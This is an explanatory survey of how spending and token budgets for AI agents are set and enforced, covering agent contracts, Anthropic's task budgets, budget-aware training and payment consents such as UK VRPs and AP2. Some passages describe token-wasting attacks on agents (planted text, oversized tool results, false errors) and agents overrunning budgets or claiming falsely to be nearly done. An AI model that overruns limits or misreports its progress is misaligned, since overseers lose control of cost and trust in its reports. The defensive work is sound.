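An agent with a contract can start other agents and give each one a contract of its own. Ye and Tan call the agent that hands out the work an orchestrator and the others workers. If the orchestrator has a budget *B*, the workers' budgets must satisfy

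b₁ + b₂ + … + b_n ≤ B.

Ye and Tan call this rule conservation. It applies to each resource separately and at every level, so a worker with 40,000 tokens can give its own helpers at most 40,000 in total.

The orchestrator can divide the budget equally, in proportion to how hard each subtask looks, or according to what the workers request, with a cap to stop any worker from claiming too much. In each case, Ye and Tan recommend holding back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and unexpected needs.

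Suppose an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10% in reserve, which leaves 90,000 for a researcher, an analyst and a writer. It weights their tasks 4:3:2 and gives the three workers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tokens respectively. When a worker finishes, its unused tokens go into a pool with the reserve.

| Event | Spent | Held by workers | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
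| The researcher finishes, having used 28,000 | 28,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| The analyst uses all 30,000 without finishing | 58,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| The orchestrator gives a second analyst 10,000 | 58,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| The second analyst finishes, having used 9,000 | 67,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. The researcher left 12,000 tokens unused, which more than covers the extra 9,000 that the analysis needed, so the pool ends 3,000 above the original reserve. Ye and Tan's printed formula for the pool doesn't quite do this. It adds the unused budget of every finished worker to the original reserve,

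B_available = B_reserve + Σ (b_j − c_j),

but never subtracts what the orchestrator has already handed out again. In the last row it gives 23,000 instead of 13,000. A programmer who copied it literally could hand out the same 10,000 tokens twice.

Agents can also share a budget instead of dividing it. Ye and Tan's published software includes an example in which a coordinator and two other agents draw on one budget of 50,000 tokens. Sharing avoids reserving tokens for agents that don't need them, but a research agent stuck in a loop can use the whole budget before the writing agent starts. Dividing the budget protects the writing agent's share, but that share can be too small to use. In Khan's test of separate budgets, the software refused all the work because no agent's share covered a single call.

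### Where the 90% saving came from

Ye and Tan tested contracts on 70 programming problems, 31 of them easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote the code, and another ran it against tests and either approved it or sent it back. The agents attempted every problem once with a contract and once without.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
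| Maximum rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Agents told their remaining budget | No | Yes |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The contracted agents used 90% fewer tokens, but the token limit can't be the reason, because no contracted run reached the hard stop at 50,000. The runs averaged 3,461 tokens, about 7% of the limit. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million, which is a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens. With 70 runs and that average, a standard deviation this small would be impossible if even one run had used more than about 30,000 tokens.

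The saving must have come from the lower cap on rounds, from telling the agents about their budgets, or from both. Ye and Tan changed these together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Allowing both groups the same number of rounds would have been a fairer test. The cap probably doesn't explain the whole saving, because calls fell by half and tokens per call also fell, from about 3,800 to about 770. Some of the drop in tokens per call could be because later rounds use more tokens, since the model has to reread a longer exchange.

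The uncontracted runs had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, twice their average, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the difference. This is a stronger reason to use contracts to stop runaway loops than to expect a 90% saving on an ordinary task.

The contracted agents solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan note that this difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to show that the contract did no harm. The result is roughly compatible with anything from a two-point improvement in the success rate to a 16-point decline. Tokens per solved problem fell from about 58,000 to about 6,500, so a company that can accept a few more failures would still gain a lot.

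A smaller test used 24 tasks in crisis communication. Agents with a quality threshold and a cap on rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without them, one of which got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

In another test, on 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, while agents with 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning solved 86%. Ye and Tan present this as a tradeoff between quality and resources. But 26% of the fast runs timed out, compared with 10% of the slower ones. If every timeout counted as a failure, the fast agents correctly solved 35 of the 37 puzzles they finished, and the slower agents solved 43 of 45. Most of the gap may therefore come from cutting agents off too early, which is a risk whenever someone sets a time limit before knowing how long the task takes.

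### No violations, and one overrun

To test conservation, Ye and Tan had three agents research, analyse and write up 50 topics with at most 100,000 tokens among them. In all 50 runs, the workers' budgets added up to no more than the total. The software checks this sum before it issues the workers' contracts, so the result confirms that the check works but doesn't show that the agents stayed within their budgets.

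In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan count this as successful enforcement. The monitor did prevent further token use, but it couldn't prevent the overrun because it receives a call's token count only after the call returns.

The overrun of 16,000 tokens is larger than the reserve that Ye and Tan recommend for a budget of 100,000. In the example above, it would have used all 10,000 tokens in reserve and 6,000 more. If the analyst and the writer had then used their full shares, the total would have been 106,000, even though the budget had been divided correctly. Reserving the most that each call could use, as Khan's software does, would prevent this but would also refuse some calls that would have fit.

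The quality of the reports also varied less with contracts. The variance was 26.7 times lower, but nearly all of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

### How a correct sum can still allow overspending

Even a simple check that agents' budgets add up to no more than the total can be implemented wrongly. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that splits an agent's budget when the agent hands work to another, giving the new agent, or child, an allowance and subtracting it from the parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so subtracting one increased the parent's balance. A parent with 10,000 tokens that gave a child −5,000 would have ended up with 15,000.

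The two balances still add up to 10,000, so a check on the sum alone would have passed even though the parent gained 5,000 tokens to spend. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and non-negative. The library also refuses to give a child an unlimited budget for any resource that is limited for its parent. Ye and Tan's rule depends on the same conditions, but they don't state them.

The rule also needs to count what the parent uses. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) adds the parent's consumption to the children's budgets before comparing the sum with the parent's limit. Under Ye and Tan's rule, an orchestrator could hand out all 100,000 tokens and then need 12,000 more to read the results. Their reserve is meant to cover such costs, but their rule doesn't require a reserve.

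*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* describes software that checks how the whole budget is divided before the first model call. The paper criticises Agent Contracts for enforcing budget conservation only after agents have consumed resources. That criticism is fair about consumption but not about allocation, because Ye and Tan's software checks allocations when it issues the contracts.

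Lowering the ceiling at each handoff doesn't limit the total either. An orchestrator with 100,000 tokens could give three workers 90,000 each, and together they could use 270,000 even though each worker's ceiling is lower than the orchestrator's. In Muruaga's design, ceilings can only fall as authority passes down the chain, and the infrastructure also records what the session has already done.

Returning unused budget creates another problem, because an agent that seems to have failed may already have spent its share. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, work through a case in which a user authorises two paid actions and the coordinator gives one each to workers A and B:

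1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unit to the parent.
4. B receives that unit and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments on a budget for two, even though every allocation added up. Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping A's unit charged until there is proof that the payment did or didn't happen. If no proof arrives, the software can write the unit off permanently but can't let anyone spend it, so some agents will lose budget they never used. That loss seems worth accepting for payments but is probably excessive for a model call that costs a cent. The guarantee also requires every payment to pass through a gateway the deployer trusts.

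*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that counts each agent's use against its own balance and that of every agent above it. If a worker uses 5,000 tokens, its balance, its parent's and the orchestrator's all fall by 5,000. The workers' limits can therefore safely add up to more than the orchestrator's budget. Three workers could each have a limit of 50,000 tokens under a total of 100,000, which is useful when nobody knows which part of the task will be the longest. But if two workers use their full limits, nothing is left for the third.

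Charging every ancestor also keeps an agent from escaping its limit by starting helpers. Copying an agent shouldn't create new budget either, so when someone starts a new agent from a saved copy in Agent libOS, the software reserves the new agent's budget out of its current parent's budget.

*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that improve themselves, treats a child agent's budget as a loan that returns to the parent when the child retires. It rejects any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget. Its permission guarantee covers the whole tree of agents, but its budget guarantee covers only one batch of loans at a time. If a parent lends, collects and lends again, staying within its limit in each batch doesn't prove that the total across all batches is within the limit.

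### Getting more budget after the run has started

Ye and Tan's scheme has no step for amending an active contract. A worker that runs out of tokens can continue only if the orchestrator issues another contract from the pool, as it did for the second analyst. This gives that part of the task more budget without raising the total. Once the full 100,000 tokens are gone, someone has to issue a new top-level contract, and its count starts at zero.

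As with any per-run limit, anyone who can start a new run can increase total usage indefinitely without violating any contract. A larger contract covering the whole day would prevent this if every run's budget had to come out of it.

Ye and Tan don't say who issues the contract at the top. Below that level, the orchestrator divides the budget, and they attribute responsibility for an overrun to how it did so. But the orchestrator is usually an AI agent too, and it may no longer exist when someone has to answer for the overrun. In practice, that falls to the deployer, so a person on the deployer's side should at least approve the total. Ye and Tan leave to future work the rules for when a contract needs human approval.

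Another approach is to decide on the extension before the run. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against attackers who make agents waste tokens. The software divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single budget, estimated from normal runs. Restarting or renaming an agent doesn't give it a new budget.

The software also sets aside 10% of the run's total as a recovery pool, so a cap of 100,000 tokens leaves 90,000 for ordinary work. A subtask can draw on the pool if it runs out of tokens, gets stuck or hits a temporary fault. The whole run has at most three recovery attempts, and nothing refills the pool, not even a successful recovery. If failures brought fresh budget, an attacker could get more by causing them. Ye and Tan's reserve is looser because it grows whenever a worker returns unused tokens and has no limit on how often the orchestrator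 may draw on it.

Chen and colleagues ran the system on simulated customer-service tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash, with and without the recovery pool.

| Attack | Success with the pool | Success without it | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that the model rereads at every step | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized results from tools | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| False error messages | 55% | 31% | 32% |

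The right-hand column suggests that a small extension is often enough. Without the pool, strict budgets apparently reduced task completion more than the attack did, since agents with no token budgets still completed 57% of tasks under the heaviest version of the planted-text attack. The pool recovered most of that loss. Under the same attack, the full system completed 43% of tasks while using 22.5% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues report only one setting, 10% and three attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how large a pool should be.

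In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) goes further and argues that agents should be able to negotiate. Foster thinks an agent's budget should depend on how valuable its goal is, what resources it will probably need and what constraints its principal has set, whereas an operating system limits a program's memory regardless of the program's purpose. An agent that is running low should simplify its approach, accept lower quality or ask for more, rather than fail abruptly.

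This makes sense for a task that is dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a database. Foster doesn't specify how the negotiation would work, though, and the agent's request may be unreliable. An agent stuck in a loop may report that it is almost finished, and an attacker who can plant text in its input can give it a convincing reason to ask for more. Muruaga rules out negotiation by the agent.

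The two positions are easier to reconcile if asking for more budget is separate from granting it. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, sends every request for review to the human at the top of the hierarchy, so a parent agent, even a faulty one, can't approve requests from agents below it. The human must still judge whether the work is worth more money.

Chen and colleagues' software could help with that judgement, because it checks the business's own records to confirm that each subtask is done, for example that an order has changed, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. If an agent has used 90,000 tokens and the software has confirmed eight of ten subtasks, granting another 20,000 is probably reasonable. If the software has confirmed none, the agent's claim that it needs only a little more shouldn't count for much.

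## Anthropic's task budgets: a limit the agent is told about but not held to

Agents under Ye and Tan's contracts could see how much budget they had left, and a monitor could halt them. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a manual page for customers who build agents on its Claude models, describes a limit that only informs the agent. The deployer's software sets a budget in tokens and Claude receives a running countdown, but nothing forces it to stop at zero. Anthropic launched the feature as a public beta in 2026, together with Claude Opus 4.7.

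### Counting down from 100,000

A task budget covers one turn, meaning everything Claude does in response to one user message. A turn can take many requests, because each time Claude asks to use one of the deployer's tools, the deployer's software runs the tool and sends back the result in a new request. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to check a program for security problems, and the budget is 100,000 tokens.

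| Request | What Claude reads or writes | Tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a first command (5,000) | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | The command's result (2,800), then more reasoning and a second command (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | The second result (1,200) and a final report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The count includes reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the text Claude writes. The software has to resend the whole conversation with every request, but each message counts only once. This check used 19,000 tokens in total. The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000, so the check could not have exceeded any task budget.

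The customer still pays for the resent text, so two agents with the same token count can have very different bills. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens in ten steps of 10,000 and another uses the same number in 50 steps of 2,000, the first resends about 450,000 tokens and the second about 2.45 million. At $5 per million input tokens, Anthropic's price for Opus 4.7, the resent text costs $2.25 for the first agent and $12.25 for the second, before any discount for reusing stored text. A company that wants to limit its spending needs a separate limit in dollars.

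### The ceiling on each request

Anthropic calls a task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happens or by how much.

Anthropic does enforce another setting, max_tokens, which cuts off the response to each request at a set length. In one of Anthropic's samples, the task budget is 64,000 tokens and max_tokens is 128,000, so a single response could be twice as long as the budget for the whole turn. Ten such responses would total 1.28 million tokens. Neither setting limits the number of requests, so using both, as Anthropic recommends for a hard cap on cost, doesn't cap the turn.

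The deployer can add the missing limit in its own software by reserving enough tokens for the longest possible response before each request, as Khan's software does. This works less well on difficult tasks. At Claude's two highest effort settings, Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens per response, so under a hard limit of 100,000 tokens the software would have to refuse any new request once the count passed 36,000. A deployer may prefer to check the count after each response and accept that one response may exceed the limit.

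### "Continue."

When Claude ends a turn because the budget has run out, the user's most natural reply is "Continue," and that message starts a new turn with a fresh budget.

Suppose the deployer sets a budget of 100,000 tokens and the operator writes "Continue." three times. The agent has now had four budgets, or 400,000 tokens, though nobody decided that the task was worth that many. The operator was just answering a message. If the software sends "Continue." automatically whenever Claude stops early, the total has no ceiling.

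Anthropic adds that the countdown currently still includes earlier turns while their text remains in the conversation. After a first turn that used all 100,000 tokens, the next countdown would presumably start near zero, and Claude might wrap up quickly. This makes the quadrupling less likely but doesn't prevent it, because Claude can exceed the budget, and earlier turns stop counting once the software removes them from the conversation.

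A message that returns a tool result continues the same turn, even if the user adds work to it, as in Anthropic's example, "Also check the Dockerfile." So whether an agent gets more budget depends on how the user's message reaches it, not on whether the message adds work.

The deployer's software can also change the total during a turn by sending a new figure in its next request. Anthropic suggests doing this when the user broadens the task. The feature doesn't require anyone to approve the change. The main drawback is that the new figure no longer matches the stored copy of the conversation, so the deployer loses some of the savings from reusing it.

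The count can also restart by accident. In a long conversation, software often replaces old messages with a summary. If Anthropic's servers do this during a turn, they keep the count. If the deployer's own software does it, the servers have no record of the deleted messages, so the software must report the remaining budget. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 128,000 tokens has used 45,000, so the software reports 83,000 and repeats that figure with every later request. If the software omits the figure, the countdown restarts at 128,000, and the agent can use 173,000 tokens in total before the countdown reaches zero. If the software instead subtracts tokens for messages that are still in the conversation, the servers count those messages twice, and Claude may rush to finish with budget left.

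To limit the whole run, the deployer needs a token count that carries over from one turn to the next. With a limit of 250,000 tokens per run, the deployer's software could allow the first turn and the first continuation in full, allow 50,000 tokens for the second continuation, and refuse the third until someone approved a new total.

### Should an agent know its limit?

Anthropic's main argument for the countdown is that it lets Claude summarise its findings and report its progress before the budget runs out. An agent that doesn't know its budget also can't adapt to it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), raising the budget from 30 searches to 100 barely changed the accuracy of an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the agent was using less than half of the smaller budget. It averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of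 100. The paper attributes the benefit of budget awareness to better decisions about what to search for, rather than to more searching.

The main argument against telling an agent its limit is that it may hurry. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window, the text it can take in at once, was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. Fortune (2025) reported that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition responded by enabling a window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally.

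This is one company's experience with an older model, and it concerns the context window rather than a task budget. A task budget gives the model an actual count, which should help with wrong estimates, but an agent may hurry even when the countdown is accurate. A drawback of Cognition's remedy is that an agent has no reason to save its work before the cut-off if it believes it has another 800,000 tokens.

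An agent can also know how much budget is left without knowing whether the task will fit. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading models could predict a range for the remaining budget at each step and warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The models were consistently too optimistic and kept using tokens on tasks that were likely to fail. Stronger models were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but this overstates the benefit of an early-stopping rule because it leaves out the loss from stopping runs that would have succeeded.

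### Training agents on varying budgets

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) from Apple and the University of Oxford tested whether training could make agents better at this. They used two small versions of the model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that they operate by writing code, and in BabyAI, a simple grid where they move objects. The AppWorld budgets limited tokens, calls to the apps, or steps (each a block of code), and the BabyAI budgets limited turns.

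For each kind of budget, Lamb and colleagues trained a separate agent on six different totals. After every step, the agent received its total and remaining budget in words. The researchers then tested it on 168 new AppWorld tasks, four times at each budget.

Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller model 19%, although both received the countdown. Some of these failures were probably due to weak general ability, since training the models only to complete tasks also helped. But after that training, they still often exceeded their budgets. Training that took the budget into account generally made the agents better both at completing tasks and at staying within budget, and the improvement carried over to budgets and tasks they hadn't seen.

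Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of including the budget in the training reward, four of which are in the table. In all four, the agent gets 1 for completing the task within budget and 0 for failing within budget. The last column shows how many percentage points, on average, each method's success rate within budget is below that of the best method at the same budget.

| Method | Reward for success over budget | Reward for failure over budget | Gap to the best method |
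|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the run off at the budget | Not possible | Not possible | 7.56 |
| No reward over budget | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty over budget | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Penalty based on how often and how far the agent overspends | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |

The fixed penalty generally made agents best at staying within budget, but they completed fewer tasks. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent is close to its limit and has a probability *p* of finishing in time if it continues, and will otherwise go over. If it stops now, it gets 0. With no reward over budget, continuing is worth *p* on average, so the agent should always continue. With the fixed penalty, continuing is worth

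p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so the agent should stop whenever *p* is below one half. If it has a 40% chance of finishing, the first rule encourages it to try and the second to give up. Giving up makes sense if an overrun is costly, but not if another thousand tokens cost a few cents.

The first row suggests that cutting agents off during training is a poor way to teach them to budget. An agent trained this way never exceeds its budget, so it can't learn what happens when it does. The exact ranking is uncertain because Lamb and colleagues trained most versions only once. When they repeated training for one of the other methods, its results varied by about ten points at some budgets.

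None of the methods kept agents within budget every time. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off outside the agent. The study fixed each total at the start, so it doesn't show how a trained agent responds when someone raises its budget halfway through. Since the experiments used small models in simulated settings, they are only weak evidence about how well Claude follows a countdown.

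Tight step budgets also led the agents to do more in each step. With a budget of ten steps, three of the trained versions made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. In BabyAI, one agent sent seven moves at once, without seeing the result of each. Grouping actions is efficient, and the instructions recommended it where possible. But if the actions were emails or deletions, the agent and anyone watching it would have fewer chances to notice a mistake.

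A generous budget has the opposite problem. The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had larger budgets, especially on hard tasks, though agents that used more also tended to complete more tasks. Anthropic recommends measuring past tasks, starting at the level that 99% of them stay within, and then testing higher or lower budgets. If a typical task uses 30,000 tokens and that level is 150,000, an agent that paces itself against 150,000 may use more than it needs to on ordinary tasks, so deployers should probably test lower budgets first.

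### What happens at the limit

The simplest rule is for the agent to stop as soon as it reaches its limit. This keeps the total predictable, but it can leave a database half moved or a customer with a refund and no explanation. Anthropic's exception for disruptive interruptions avoids some of these problems, but Claude must judge how disruptive stopping would be and what counts as one action, when moving a database might count as one or ten thousand. A deployer could instead list the actions that an agent may finish after reaching its limit and set a separate limit for each.

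Another option is to make the agent save its work while it still has budget. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, describe software that does this. It tracks the share of the budget that the agent has spent and whether the agent has saved anything durable, such as a draft or a checkpoint from which it could resume. If the agent has saved nothing, the software applies these rules:

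1. Below a first threshold, the agent may continue as it likes, subject to the system's other rules.
2. Between the first and second thresholds, the software redirects it to saving its work.
3. Above the second threshold, it may only take actions that save work.
4. At the full budget, the software stops the run and records a failure.

In one of Tripathi and colleagues' test cases, an agent has spent $7 of a $10 budget without saving anything and proposes more research. The software must refuse and require the agent to save first. With thresholds of 60% and 85%, for example, the software would redirect the agent once it had spent $6 and allow it only to save once it had spent $8.50.

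A single expensive action can jump over both thresholds. At $5.90, the agent is still below 60%, so the software could allow an action costing $4, which would leave only ten cents for saving. Tripathi and colleagues also give a stricter rule that prevents this. Let *C* be the amount spent so far, *c* the cost of the next action, *R* the most that saving would cost after that action, and *B* the budget. The software allows an action that doesn't save work only if

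C + c + R ≤ B.

If saving costs at most $1, the $4 action fails this test, because $5.90 + $4 + $1 = $10.90. The agent could still spend up to $3.10 on its next action. If the cost estimates are high enough, the rule reserves enough money to attempt a save, but it can't guarantee that the save succeeds.

Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with one that checked only permissions and spending. Under the simpler system, 18 of 44 runs that used up their budgets had saved nothing, compared with none of 44 under theirs. Task completion fell from 90.7% to 86.9% under their system, but it also added rules about data, approvals and delegation, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from making agents save their work. The test also didn't fully check the quality of the saved work, and an agent could meet the requirement by saving a poor draft.

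The threshold rules also stop requiring saves once the agent has saved something acceptable. An agent that saves a draft at $2 can spend the other $8 on work that it then loses. Limiting how much the agent can spend between saves would fix this. With a $3 limit, it would have to save again by $5 and by $8.

A deployer could combine these approaches by giving the agent a budget of 80,000 tokens, requiring it to save its work by that point, and enforcing a hard stop at 100,000. The agent should know both figures so that it can use the last 20,000 tokens to finish cleanly without treating them as part of its normal allowance. If the work is still incomplete, whoever is asked to grant more tokens can read the saved draft before deciding, instead of just writing "Continue."

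## Payment consents and agent wallets: limits set by the person whose money is spent

An agent can overrun a task budget because nothing outside the model enforces it. But when an agent spends money, a bank or wallet company has to move the money and can refuse. Several payment schemes use this power to enforce a total the payer has chosen. The UK's variable recurring payments (VRPs) are a good first example because their rules are precise and they can work without any AI.

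### A consent with two limits

With a VRP, a customer gives a payment provider, such as a savings app, standing permission to take varying amounts from a bank account on varying dates. The customer authorises this consent once, by logging in to the bank, and the provider can then send payments without asking again. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026), part of the UK standard's customer guidelines, requires the bank to reject any payment outside the agreed limits.

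A 2020 order from the UK's competition authority required OBIE, the body then responsible for the standard, to develop VRPs. Nine banks must support them for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. Banks and providers can agree on other uses, such as paying bills.

The table gives the main fields of a consent, based on Open Banking's technical specification, *Domestic VRP consents*. The two amounts come from *Creating a cVRP Consent*, instructions that the payment company Modulr wrote for its customers. The other details are illustrative.

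| Field | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account that receives the money | An energy company's account |
| Maximum per payment | The most that one payment can take | £250 |
| Maximum per period | The most that all payments can take in a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year | £1,000 a month |
| Alignment | Whether periods follow the calendar or start from the date of the consent | Calendar |
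| Start and end dates | When the provider may use the consent | From 16 June, with no end date |

Every consent must have a maximum per payment and at least one periodic limit. It can have up to six periodic limits, one for each length of period, and every bank has to support all six. According to Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, providers would otherwise design their services around whichever bank supported the fewest limits, and customers would have less control.

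If periods follow the calendar, the bank reduces the first limit in proportion to the days left. A consent that starts on 16 June covers 15 of June's 30 days, so its first limit is

£1,000 × 15/30 = £500.

The bank would then respond to payments like this:

| Date | Payment requested | Already paid this month | Monthly limit | Bank's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | £250 | £0 | £500 | Pays |
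| 25 June | £250 | £250 | £500 | Pays |
| 28 June | £40 | £500 | £500 | Refuses, because the total would be £540 |
| 2 July | £300 | £0 | £1,000 | Refuses, because the payment is over £250 |
| 3 July | £240 | £0 | £1,000 | Pays |

The reduction stops a provider from taking two full months' money around the first reset. The provider can still do so around the reset at the end of July, which is the usual weakness of calendar periods.

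The provider must not send payments that exceed the limits, and the bank must not make them, so the bank's count protects the customer if the provider's count is wrong. Rejected payments don't count towards the limit, but refunded payments still do. If an agent buys the wrong item for £250, gets a refund and buys the right one for £250, it has used £500 of the limit. This is inconvenient when the agent makes an honest mistake, but it also stops a faulty agent from buying and returning goods all month.

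### Cancelling and replacing a consent

A customer can cancel through either the provider or the bank. If the customer cancels with the provider, the provider must tell the bank, which deletes the consent. The provider can't take more money unless the customer authorises a new one. A customer who withdraws access at the bank can later restore the same consent by authenticating again, but nobody may change its limits. In both cases, payments the provider has already sent may still go through.

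Nobody can raise the limit on an existing consent. Providers may edit a consent to move it to a new version of the technical standard, but Open Banking requires banks to reject any edit that changes the amounts or dates. A higher limit needs a new consent, which the customer must authorise at the bank.

But the new consent doesn't automatically replace the old one. A customer can give any number of consents for the same payee, and the bank counts each one separately. If a customer with a £1,000 consent authorises another for £1,500 and forgets to cancel the first, the provider can take up to £2,500 a month.

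Even if the customer cancels the first consent, the count under the new one starts at zero. Suppose the provider has taken £1,000 by 15 July, and the customer replaces the consent that day with one for £1,500 per calendar month. The new limit for the rest of July is £1,500 × 17/31, or about £823, so the provider can take a total of about £1,823 in July. If the new period starts from the date of consent instead, the provider can take the full £1,500 immediately.

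A consent with no end date lasts until the customer cancels it, even if the provider hasn't used it for over a year. With a limit of £1,000 a month, it allows up to £12,000 a year. A customer who expects a few expensive months but a modest annual bill could add a yearly limit of £3,000 to the same consent.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases by AI agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Version 0.2, announced in Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, lets agents pay while the user is away, for example to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

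AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may do. A purchase in the user's absence works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one describing what it may buy and the other how it may pay.
2. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software rather than a language model.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and amount.
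4. The merchant checks the purchase against the first open mandate.
5. The company that supplies the card or other payment details, which AP2 calls the credential provider, checks the payment against the second. The card network may check it too.
6. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the payment details are valid for this purchase.

All of these checks must run in deterministic code, so persuading a language model to approve a payment isn't enough. The payment mandate can limit the amount, the merchants, the payment methods and the dates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

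The sample mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets an agent make a payment of up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent then makes a purchase for $199. The sample has no cumulative limit. AP2 offers one, called a budget, but it is optional and meant for mandates that the agent may use repeatedly. If a mandate has a budget, the check before each payment includes the total of earlier payments.

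Suppose a user allows up to $200 per purchase, once a month, for up to 12 purchases. The agent can then spend up to $2,400 in total, unless the user also sets a budget. A $1,000 budget would stop it after five purchases of $200. The cap on the number of purchases is also optional, so a monthly mandate with neither a budget nor a purchase cap has no limit on total spending until it expires. A VRP customer can't leave the total open, because every VRP consent has a periodic limit.

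Unless the user has allowed repeated use, a mandate should cover only one purchase, so the maximum for that purchase is also the total limit. Under AP2, agents should not present an open mandate again unless they have received a rejection of the previous attempt. But the agent itself has to follow this rule, so a faulty agent could still reuse a mandate unless the credential provider also keeps track of used ones.

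AP2's budget applies to one mandate, so it can't limit the total across several. A user who approves 20 mandates of $200 each has authorised $4,000. This matters more when someone asks an agent to handle the shopping for a year than it does for one-off purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the one-off examples of buying a pair of shoes if the price falls below $100 and buying two concert tickets for at most $1,000.

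Even when a user sets a budget, the software that checks payments may not add up what the agent has spent. Farigate's software, which checks agents' payments against AP2 mandates, records the budget as evidence but doesn't yet enforce it. If an agent with a $1,000 budget had already made five $200 payments, the software would let a sixth through unless another party refused it.

### Wallets with a cap built in

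Coinbase and Cloudflare put the limits in the wallet the agent pays from. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched its wallets in February 2026 with spending limits for each session and each transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Like a per-run limit, the session limit resets whenever a new session starts.

Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* describes wallets that Cloudflare had announced but not yet launched when the article was published. The owner has a main wallet and creates a separate one for each agent, with a spending cap, a limit per transaction and a list of approved merchants. A company could give each employee's agent a weekly budget.

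The balance of a separate wallet can also act as a cumulative limit. If the owner puts $10 in an agent's wallet and the agent can't borrow or draw on the main wallet, it can't lose more than $10. This limit doesn't reset each day or session. Automatic top-ups remove it, because the wallet then refills as fast as the agent spends.

Dakota, a payment company, lets customers cap spending per payee and in total. Customers need the total cap because caps per payee add up, just as separate budgets for each agent do. Dakota also counts payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made, each toward the period in which it is due. Otherwise, an agent with $1,000 left for the month could schedule three payments of $800 for the same Friday.

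### Why the payer should set the total

A good argument for these arrangements is that the person whose money is at stake knows how much they can afford to lose and has a reason to limit the loss. The merchant, by contrast, earns more when the agent spends more, and the company that provides the agent may too. The payer also doesn't need to understand how the agent works to decide that they could tolerate losing £1,000 but not £10,000.

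A limit that is too low also mainly hurts the person who set it. If the user authorises $1,000 for concert tickets and they cost $1,040, the agent can't buy them, and they may sell out while the user is asleep. A user who wants to avoid that can set a higher limit and accept the risk.

The bank or wallet company only has to add up payments and refuse any that would take the total over the limit. It doesn't have to judge whether a purchase is sensible. The agent can't get round a hard limit like this by sending more requests.

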